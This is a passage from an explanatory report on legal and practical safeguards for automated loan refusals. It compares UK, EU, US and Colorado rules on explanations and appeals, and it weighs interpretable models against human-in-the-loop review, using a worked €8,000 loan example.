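Many borrowers won't benefit from either option, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. That includes much of what a bank collects from someone applying for a personal loan. An ordinary bank customer is therefore likely to get less than the regulations' mention of lending suggests, although federal credit law separately entitles her to the principal reasons for a refusal.

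Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to start on the same day, 1 January 2027. The state's first AI Act, SB 24-205 of 2024, set the trigger differently. It covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a *substantial factor* in making one, so an officer's involvement did not by itself end the customer's rights. A customer who was refused would receive the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed and where its data came from, a chance to correct false data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Lenders' duties will come from the 2026 law, whose trigger and remedies may differ from those of the 2024 Act.

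The 2024 wording would have helped the woman with the repaid loan. An officer who relied on her score and signed the refusal might have taken the case outside the UK and California rules, but the score would still have been a substantial factor in the decision. This test also gives a bank no reason to add a hurried human signature, since doing so wouldn't let it avoid giving reasons.

### What the lender needs before it runs at Level 5

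Suppose the bank operates in the UK and wants its system to refuse loans without an officer. The table uses the €8,000 application to show what the bank needs.

| What the bank needs | What it means for this applicant | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted legal basis, and no special category data unless a condition is met | The model scores income, employment and debts, and ignores payments that reveal her health | Article 22B |
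| An assessment of the risks to customers, where these are likely to be high | The bank considers in advance what happens when the register lists a repaid loan | General data protection law |
| Notice when she applies | The form tells her that a system will decide, which kinds of data it uses and what may follow | General data protection law |
| Reasons with the refusal | The letter gives her score, the 30% ratio and the loans behind it, and explains how to object | Article 22C, as the ICO reads it |
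| A record of the decision | An employee can see which debts the system counted and where each came from | Recommended by the ICO |
| A way to send facts and contest the result | She uploads the closing statement through a link in the letter | Article 22C |
| A reviewer who can change the result | He checks the statement, changes 30% to 22%, has the application scored again and can reverse the refusal | Article 22C, as the ICO reads it |
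| An answer in time | The bank must act within a month, but answers within a week because she needs the car | One month is the law; the week is what the gate requires |

The bank described earlier has good logs and an appeals desk that takes three weeks. It could probably meet the UK's legal requirements with a better refusal letter and properly trained reviewers. It would still fail the stricter test of a *working* route, because three weeks is too long for some borrowers. Taken seriously, the safeguards position therefore requires more than the UK statute does.

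The bank could also prevent some disputes by using a duty it already has. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) recommends giving people secure online access to the information a firm holds on them, partly so that they can check it. For loans, this would serve the same purpose as showing applicants their debts before the system calculates their scores.

### Safeguards that nobody uses

Critics object that a right of challenge protects only people who use it. Even a good appeals process does not help an applicant who assumes the bank must be right or has no energy for a dispute. The ICO warns that people in precarious financial situations may be less able to understand or challenge a decision, and such people are likely to be common among the applicants a lender refuses.

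The objection can be put as a comparison. Let *r* be the share of wrongly refused applicants who object, *s* the share of those objections that succeed, and *d* the share of wrong refusals that an officer would catch beforehand. Appeals correct more errors than prior checks only if

r × s > d.

Suppose that nine in ten justified objections succeed and that an officer would catch four in ten wrong refusals. Appeals then correct more errors than the officer would only if more than 44% of wrongly refused applicants object, which means at least seven of the bank's 15. Even then, each error the officer catches is worth more than one corrected on appeal, because she catches it before the letter goes out. The share of customers who actually object has to come from the evidence on appeals.

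Firms may also fail to offer the safeguards at all. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to the legal directory Chambers. An employer that doesn't know its decisions are automated is unlikely to tell candidates they have a right to contest them. Mondaq, a legal news site, adds that employers did not consistently make sure candidates could challenge the results.

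Supporters can fairly reply that the ICO's recruitment findings come from conversations held before the new articles took effect, when the UK still had its version of the stricter rule. A prohibition had not made these employers notice what their software was doing, which suggests an enforcement problem that either approach would have to solve. The findings also come from hiring, and a lender with a regulator and a complaints department may do better.

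The answer to the main objection is that firms often cause low rates of challenge themselves. If a firm writes "you did not meet our criteria", few customers object, because they have nothing specific to dispute. If it instead lists a customer's loans and asks "Is any of this wrong?" beside a button for uploading proof, she can object in minutes. Ministers could require this kind of design under Article 22D, which lets them regulate how and when firms provide the safeguards. A regulator could also send test applications with planted errors to see whether the process for objecting works, much as a bank can plant errors to test its officers.

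Successful challenges can also help people who never complain. If three applicants prove that the same register failed to remove their repaid loans, the bank can find everyone else with a loan recorded there and score them again. A check before each decision might correct each file separately without anyone noticing the pattern. But challenges reveal the pattern only if the bank looks for it, and the ICO's draft says firms should, not must, do this kind of monitoring.

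The reply works best for errors that many customers share. If a clerk attached a stranger's debt to one woman's file, other applicants' appeals won't expose the mistake. She has to notice it herself, and if she gives up after reading the refusal, the safeguards won't help her.

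## The case for making specific reasons the test

A customer learns little from an officer's signature or an appeals desk if nobody at the bank knows why the model refused her. Supporters of a third position therefore ask whether the bank can state the true, specific reasons for her refusal. If it can't, they consider the model unfit for lending decisions, no matter who signs off.

On this view, the test applies first to the choice of model, and the bank needs to ask how much a model may do alone only once the model has passed. Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a model that draws on 2,000 details from applicants' bank statements and produces only a probability of default. An officer who approves the model's refusals at Level 4 cannot tell an applicant which details mattered, because she doesn't know. The old scorecard would pass the test even at Level 5, because it stores the points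 for every factor.

### What US law makes a lender say

US credit law comes close to this position, and it predates lenders' use of machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and in 1976 Congress added a duty to give reasons. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, applies that duty to every "adverse action", which covers refusing a loan, closing a credit account, refusing to raise a credit limit and worsening the terms of an existing account. The lender must notify the customer within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give its reasons or tell her how to get them.

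Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons. It rejects two common explanations: that the application did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. "You scored 484 and needed 500" is therefore not an acceptable reason, even if it is true.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes official comments on the regulation. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose all the principal reasons, though the CFPB says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must name the real factor even if the customer can't see how it relates to repaying a loan, as with the age of her car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her,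 so "length of residence" is enough.

With a scorecard, the lender must also decide which factors were the principal ones. The comments describe two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The other compares them with the average for all applicants. The following figures are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
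|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 190 | 192 | −2 | 215 | −25 |
| Years in the same job | 164 | 160 | +4 | 170 | −6 |
| Debt ratio | 130 | 152 | −22 | 145 | −15 |
| Total | 484 | 504 | −20 | 530 | −46 |

The debt ratio is almost the whole explanation under the first method, but it ranks second to income under the second. A letter that listed both factors would still point her towards the error, but one that gave only the second method's top factor would lead her to collect payslips instead. The comments don't let a lender leave out a principal reason, but they don't define how large a difference makes a factor principal. So even a transparent scorecard doesn't produce a single list of true reasons, because the list depends on whom the bank compares her with.

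The US duty also covers decisions by people. If an officer decides on her own judgement, the refusal letter must give the factors in the file that she actually reviewed. If an application scores in the grey band between approval and refusal, and an officer then refuses it, the letter must draw its reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment. If the system and the officer had different grounds for the same refusal, the bank would have to look carefully at what each contributed.

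A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers information from credit reports. A lender that relies on such a report must say so. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. ECOA's duty applies only to creditors, but the FCRA applies to anyone who takes adverse action based on such a report, including insurers, landlords and employers.

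The two duties are separate because a score is only one input to a lender's decision. The factors that lowered a customer's credit score may not be the reasons the lender refused her, and under the comments, listing them does not satisfy ECOA. The FCRA notice would help the woman in the example in a different way, by showing her that the bank relied on an outside report, where the repaid loan probably still appears.

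### The circulars on complex models

In May 2022 the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to models that nobody can readily interpret. It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own methods is no defence. This makes an unexplainable model unlawful for credit decisions however well it predicts, which is almost exactly the third position.

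The circular left some room for opaque models. It does not forbid lenders from using software that approximates such a model after the fact and names the factors that seem to have mattered. But a footnote says that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, and some lenders ticked the nearest one for their letters to customers. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that a near match is not enough. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender sees the profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the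 lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

According to the circular, the duty has two purposes. It makes lenders less likely to discriminate, because they know they must explain their decisions, and it gives customers reasons they can use to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. It covered 67 documents in all, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The bureau gave general reasons. It wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it saw no reason firms would need the old documents to remain. It did not say that it had misread the law in either circular, and it described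 the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The duty survived because it comes from ECOA, Regulation B and the official comments, which still require accurate and specific reasons. The circulars stated that they imposed no legal requirements. The bureau amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters. The main change removes a test for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. A lender can now argue that the 2022 conclusion was only one regulator's reading, but it would still have to explain how it can accurately state reasons that it cannot identify.

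The withdrawal mainly makes federal enforcement less likely. States can still act, and two months later Massachusetts announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's employees chose reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu. The menu sometimes lacked factors that the company's models used, such as the ranking of the applicant's school, and when the true reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model produced nothing specific, an employee had to work out why the lending model had declined the applicant, without any insight into that model.

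Earnest denied the allegations, and no court tested them. If they are accurate, Earnest had a person involved when the customer needed an explanation, but that person could only guess at the reasons. That would help explain why supporters of this position put the model ahead of human sign-off. The settlement requires the company to keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction and a note of how it used that prediction, and to retain its documentation of the decision for four years.

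### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Europe's leading case on explanations, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision. That phrase comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask a firm what it does with their data. The agency went to court, claiming its method was a trade secret. It lost in October 2019, and the judgment became final. By then it had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It told her nothing more after the judgment, and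 the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that what she already had was enough.

CK sued again. As the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts, the administrative court in Vienna found clear signs that the agency's account was false. The information it had given CK showed very good credit standing, yet its actual profiling had marked her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should hand over four things:

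- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

To let her check these, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

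The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a firm must explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court does not require it in every case.

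Sending CK the algorithm would not be enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, reports that the Court rejected both a bare mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The right to an explanation is meant to help people contest automated decisions under Article 22, and CK can't do that with an equation she doesn't understand.

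The CJEU also ruled that if a firm thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. A credit agency can therefore still keep parts of its method from customers, but only if the authority or court agrees.

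The judgment largely settles the old dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, at least for solely automated decisions. If an officer played a meaningful part in refusing a customer, she would have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act instead. US law covers both kinds of decision, and it requires the lender to write to the customer without waiting for her to complain. But a US lender may give only "debt ratio" as its reason, whereas a European lender has to explain how it used her data.

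### Fines for missing explanations

The Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why its system had rejected a credit card application. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision* dates the fine to May 2023. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports that the commissioner, Meike Kamp, said firms must justify automated decisions in a "valid and comprehensible manner".

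Hamburg's data protection regulator then imposed a larger fine, of €492,000, on a financial company. It disclosed the fine on 30 September 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025). The company's system had refused credit card applications with no human input, and the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, records that some applicants had good credit. When customers asked for reasons, the company sent boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

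PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that on 25 September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had broken Article 22. An energy supplier had rejected a customer based on the agency's automated score. The authority went further than a fine by immediately restricting the processing and ordering both companies to disclose how they had used it.

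Boilerplate is easy to punish because the letter itself proves the violation, but a specific, false reason is much harder to catch. CK discovered the contradiction in hers only because the agency had told her that her credit was good, and getting even that far took her several years of litigation. To enforce accuracy, a regulator would need to compare a sample of letters with the lender's records.

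### Two letters to the same applicant

Suppose that on the bank's scorecard each percentage point of debt ratio costs two points. Her monthly income is €2,000, and the bank thinks she repays €600 a month. The bank could write:

> Thank you for your interest in a loan. After a careful assessment under our lending policy, we cannot approve your application because you did not reach the score we require. Our assessment takes many factors into account. You are welcome to apply again in six months.

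This letter breaks Regulation B, because it gives only the two reasons that the regulation rejects, the lender's own policy and a score that was too low. It would also fail the CJEU's test, since it doesn't mention any of her data. A more accurate letter would say:

> We have refused your application for €8,000. Our scoring system made this decision. You scored 484 points, and the pass mark is 500. The main reason is your debt ratio, the share of your monthly income that goes on repaying debt. We calculated it as 30%, based on a monthly income of €2,000 and three loans that the credit register lists as open: a car loan (€240 a month), a student loan (€200) and a personal loan (€160). You would have reached the pass mark with a ratio of 22% or less and nothing else changed. If you have repaid any of these loans, or if a figure is wrong, you can send us proof through the link below. An employee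 who can change the decision will reply within a week.

She would see at once that she no longer has the personal loan. Without its €160, her repayments come to €440, which is 22% of her income and just low enough to pass. In the US, the bank would have to add standard wording about discrimination and about its use of a credit report.

Much of the second letter goes beyond what Regulation B requires. The bank could comply by naming her debt ratio as the principal reason, with no figure and no list of loans. That would be accurate and would at least make her think about her debts, but somebody who had forgotten about the closed loan might conclude that the bank was right. The promise of a reviewer also goes beyond Regulation B, which entitles her to reasons but not to an appeal. The lack of an appeal is a weakness of making reasons the only test.

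### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known argument for restricting which models may be used. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she distinguishes an interpretable model, such as a scorecard, whose own workings people can follow, from an opaque model paired with a second program that explains it.

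Rudin objects to the second program mainly because it can't be fully faithful to the opaque model. If it reproduced everything the model does, the bank could use it instead. Suppose it matches the model's decisions in 90% of cases. If the bank refuses 300 people a month and the mismatches are evenly spread, about 30 of them would get letters based on a program that would have approved them. Even when the program and the model both refuse someone, they may do so because of different factors.

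She also argues that complicated models make mistakes in the data harder to find. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, which can draw on more than 130 answers about a defendant. If clerks independently get 1% of the answers wrong, the chance that a form with 130 answers contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a scorecard with three factors, it is about 3%. Most mistakes on the long form may hardly matter, but defendants could not tell which ones do.

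Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models predict less well, so a bank that insists on them will refuse more people who would have repaid. She calls this trade-off a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and existing debt. She points to a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She also reasons that where many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. That is plausible, but it needs testing on each kind of data.

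Tests on credit data partly support Rudin. In 2018, FICO and several partners held a contest in which teams were asked to build an opaque model of home-equity borrowing and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and reported that it predicted about as well as the opaque ones they had tried. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues found in *Machine learning for credit scoring* (2022) that standard logistic regression, the method behind many scorecards, did worse than random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They then added simple rules from small trees to the regression. On four real credit datasets, the improved model was competitive with the random forest and remained readable.

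A bank that keeps an old scorecard may therefore lose some accuracy, but much of that loss comes from the scorecard's design rather than from interpretability itself. These tests used conventional credit data, so they are much weaker evidence about a model that uses 2,000 details from bank statements. With that much data, an opaque model's advantage could be larger, and an interpretable model might need so many rules that no customer could follow them.

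The size of the accuracy gap matters a great deal. Suppose an opaque model gets 950 of the bank's 1,000 monthly decisions right and an interpretable one gets 940. If the bank wrongly refuses about 15 people a month, giving people better reasons could hardly expose enough mistakes to make up for ten more wrong decisions. With a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, the interpretable model makes only one extra wrong decision a month, and correcting a single refusal after a repaid loan comes to light would make up for it.

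To account for this, Rudin suggests barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker version would require a firm that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Lenders would probably accept this readily, since a careful bank would run that comparison anyway. Strict supporters of the reasons test would reject the opaque model even when it predicts better because, in their view, the bank must still explain its decision to the individual applicant.

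That stricter view is hardest to defend in fraud detection, because a bank has to keep its detection patterns from fraudsters, who would find an interpretable model easier to evade. The CJEU's answer on trade secrets suggests a solution. The bank would have to know and record the specific reason for freezing an account and, if the customer disputes the freeze, show a regulator or court whatever it withheld from her.

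## The case against relying on a human in the loop

The last of the four positions opposes relying on an officer to sign a refusal before the letter goes out. Its supporters say people are poor at catching a machine's mistakes. They think adding an officer often makes a process look controlled when it isn't, and gives the bank someone to blame when a refusal turns out to be wrong.

Critics of human-in-the-loop review want firms to prove that a human check works before relying on it, and to put more effort into the rest of the process. They don't conclude that machines should decide everything.

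### Green's objections to oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents, of which 23 were laws or bills and the rest mostly official guidance and manuals. Some restrict fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others require that staff be able to overrule the algorithm. The strictest ones call for "meaningful" oversight by people who also understand the algorithm and weigh other information. Green writes about government but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere.

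He thinks all these policies fail in practice. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages organisations to have someone sign off as a formality. Letting people overrule the algorithm helps only if they do so in the right cases, and in most of the research he reviews they rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. The demanding policies require things that either didn't improve decisions in those studies or that people could hardly manage, such as not relying on the algorithm at all.

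His explanation is that organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to say when it is wrong. He argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. A loan officer who can't predict repayment as well as the scorecard has no obvious way to tell which of its predictions will be wrong. This is a good argument against letting her overrule the score on instinct. It applies less to the repaid loan, because she can read a closing statement without predicting anything.

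Green illustrates the confusion with the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Rudin criticises, if they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences. A bank has the same problem if it says that its scorecard makes lending more accurate and also that its officers decide independently.

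Some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Green replies that if staff often need to overrule an algorithm, the organisation should repair it or stop using it. Frequent overruling is also weak evidence that staff are using judgement. An officer who reversed 30 of the bank's 300 monthly refusals at random would look independent, but on average she would help only one or two of the 15 people the bank had wrongly refused. Planting errors among the refusals is a better test because it shows whether she reverses the right ones.

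Green would replace these policies with *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision, with evidence that any human check works, and then get public approval. The first requirement would transfer easily to a bank, which could show its regulator how many planted errors its officers catch. Public approval makes more sense for a government agency than for a private lender. Green would also let a trustworthy algorithm make most or all decisions that need little individual discretion, so his position could allow Level 5 for ordinary loans.

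### The MABA-MABA trap

Engineers once listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers still think this way. When they notice a weakness in the machine, such as its failure to consider context, they add a person who has the matching strength. This is a trap because the combination of person and machine has weaknesses of its own.

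The bank's officer may delay all 300 letters, bring her own prejudices to some of them, and have too long a queue to consider anyone's circumstances. The bank would then lose some of the scorecard's speed and consistency without gaining the context she was meant to supply. Crootof and colleagues also warn of "skill fade", the loss of abilities that people no longer practise. An officer who hasn't assessed an application from scratch for five years may not recognise an unusual one.

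Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely say what the person in the loop is for. They list nine possible roles: correcting errors, keeping things running when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting the customer's dignity, taking responsibility, slowing the process down, preserving a job, helping customers use the system, and merely showing that the firm has done something. They suspect that many people in the loop now play only the last role.

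How a bank should judge its officer depends on the role it chooses for her. If she is there to correct errors, the bank should count the errors she catches. If she is there to protect the applicant's dignity, the applicant probably needs to hear from her, and a signature on an internal screen does not serve that purpose. If she is there to slow the process down, she can succeed without catching any errors.

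The three authors disagree with one another about how far to trust people or algorithms, and they take no position on which decisions a machine should make. They criticize lawmakers who regulate the person in the loop but neglect the system around her.

### Who takes the blame

Crootof and colleagues borrow the term *moral crumple zone* from the researcher M.C. Elish. A person in an automated system can take the blame and so protect the technology and those who chose it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

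One of their examples is the USS *John McCain*, a US destroyer that collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let steering pass between stations by accident. A display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

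Green describes a similar reaction in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

A bank could do the same to the officer who signed the €8,000 refusal. Her manager could truthfully say that she had full authority to reject it. But the manager set the length of her queue, chose a credit register that is slow to remove repaid loans, and bought software that doesn't show where each debt came from. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly be responsible for a final decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on liability for AI products, proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

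The applicant may not care which employee the bank blames, since her complaint is against the bank. But blaming the error on one careless officer affects other customers, because it gives the bank less reason to look at the register.

### What happens when people check a machine

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of omission if she never looks at the list of debts because the system raised no alarm. She makes an error of commission if she sees a closing statement in the file and signs the refusal anyway. The false 30% is more likely to cause an error of omission, because nothing in front of her contradicts it.

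Checking an AI's decisions is hard partly because the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people making judgments with an AI's help, describes such an AI as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The bank's officer is in the same position. If 285 of 300 proposed refusals are correct, an officer who checks carefully will confirm 19 refusals for every one she should stop.

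Much of the best-known evidence is old. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if nobody answered, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

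An error rate of 44% is terrible for the people accused, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were bad at catching errors. They may have started with the same mix of cases, in which 7 of every 100 accusations were right. If they upheld those 7 and between 5 and 6 wrong ones, about 44% of the upheld accusations would be wrong, although the reviewers would have stopped more than 87 of the 93 errors. The reviewed cases may also have been quite different from the start, so these percentages don't show how good the reviewers were.

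Green reports a clearer failure from London, where police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Even the older record includes some success. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overruled many of the tool's errors.

Newer work finds that automation bias persists, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one randomised experiment it describes, 2,784 participants annotated data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. Annotating data is very different from lending, but the effect of effort probably carries over, because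 confirming a loan refusal takes one click, while reversing it may mean finding documents and writing a justification.

In the older experiments that Green reviews, explanations didn't help people make better use of algorithmic predictions. Some made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in one case people trusted the algorithm more even though the explanations had nothing to do with how it worked. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, summarises more encouraging research on people, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but that they reduce it when checking the machine's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

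That finding suggests that the bank should design the officer's screen to show details she can check. "Debt ratio: 22 points below average" sounds authoritative but gives her none. If the screen lists three loans, each with its lender and the date of the last repayment, she can notice in seconds that one has had no repayment for months.

The parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. Agreeing with good advice is sensible, so a high agreement rate is worrying only if it stays high when the advice is wrong.

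### German loan officers and the traffic light

In *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues studied people who do this work. They held a roundtable with 13 experts on consumer credit in Germany and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The study covers loans of up to about €1 million.

The lenders' systems combine the bank's own data with an outside credit score and show the result as a traffic light. Green means the front-desk advisor should generally approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. If the system can't reach a clear answer, it shows yellow, and the advisor passes the case to a risk analyst, who looks at additional criteria and decides largely independently of the recommendation.

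Staff can also bypass the system. One advisor described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension would start. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system registered only that he had no current income. Another interviewee recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave, which the bank handled manually because their situation didn't fit the form. Züger and colleagues call this a *special case handling role* and add it to Crootof's list.

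The same freedom can harm customers. An advisor said that colleagues sometimes turn down a business because the bank once had a default in that sector. A researcher had heard of a lender that rejects applications when an employee has a bad gut feeling, even if everything looks fine on paper.

Some employees didn't understand the system they were supposed to check. Managers said in interviews that it followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, but staff who worked with it every day called it AI, and some experts greatly overestimated what it could do. An officer who thinks the system has learned from millions of borrowers may hesitate to question a rule that her managers wrote.

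These interviews show what people in lending do and value, but can't show how often an officer signs a wrong refusal. People who have spent years in a profession may also overestimate how much it depends on their experience.

At such a bank, the applicant with the false debt ratio would have reached an analyst only if her score of 484 produced a yellow light. If it produced a red light, the advisor at the front desk would have been the best person to help her, by going through her loans with her before the system scored her. Züger and colleagues warn that people who apply online may have to check their data themselves, often without knowing which data matter.

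### Contestability by design

If a person at the end of the process is a weak safeguard, a bank can make errors easier to find at every earlier stage. Almada (2019) calls this *contestability by design* in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*. He argues that a right to human intervention often fails because people lack the information to use it, or because the person who intervenes adds their own biases. He therefore wants the means of contesting a decision to be a requirement at each stage of a system's life, starting with the first plans.

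In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues reviewed the literature on this idea and derived five features a system should have and six practices for the people who build and run it. The table applies the features to the loan.

| Feature | What it involves | In the €8,000 application |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone, such as a second system that can disagree with it | An outside program works out her debts from her account payments, finds no recent repayments on one loan, and sends the case to an officer |
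| Interactive control | People can correct a decision or add missing context | The officer marks the loan as repaid, and the system recalculates the ratio as 22% |
| Explanations | An account of the decision and of why the firm considers it a good one | The letter lists the loans and says why the bank looks at monthly repayments |
| Requests for human review | An exchange of arguments with someone who can change the result | She, or a debt adviser acting for her, sends the closing statement and gets a reply that deals with it |
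| Tools for scrutiny | Information that lets outsiders examine the whole system | A consumer group can see how often outdated register entries lead to refusals |

The practices start with *ex-ante safeguards*. Before building the system, the bank works out whom the system could harm, what those people may contest and who will answer them. The bank could refuse to launch the system until a test customer has managed to get a false loan removed from their file.

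*Agonistic* development means letting the people affected by a system argue with its developers about how it represents them. Borrowers and debt advisers might object that the planned form has nowhere to enter a severance payment, or that the bank trusts the register too much. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a single consultation can become "participation theater".

For *quality assurance*, the bank tests the system on varied cases before launch and finds out what its reviewers need in order to intervene. After launch, it monitors results for unfair patterns and uses successful objections to find faults.

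The remaining practices concern the people around the system. *Risk mitigation* includes teaching staff and customers what the system can and can't do. Some of the German loan staff evidently needed this training. *Third-party oversight* lets a regulator or civil society group inspect the system, including parts the firm has good reason to keep from the public.

Contestability by design still needs people, and Alfrink and colleagues want reviewers to have real authority. They also report Almada's suggestion that firms compare the results of human and fully automated decisions, in case the humans make things worse. Unlike a simple approval step, contestability by design also gives the customer, the developers and outside bodies a chance to find the error.

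Alfrink and colleagues synthesized the framework from other people's proposals and present it as preliminary. They don't identify which of the eleven elements help customers most, and a small lender couldn't afford all of them. In the case of the repaid loan, the list of debts and the automatic comparison would probably help most. Public debate about the model would matter more to someone whose circumstances the model can't represent, like the man with the severance payment.

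### Can better conditions rescue the human check?

Defenders of human oversight reply that the failures come from bad conditions. They expect the officer to catch many more errors if she is given enough time, proper training, information of her own and real authority.

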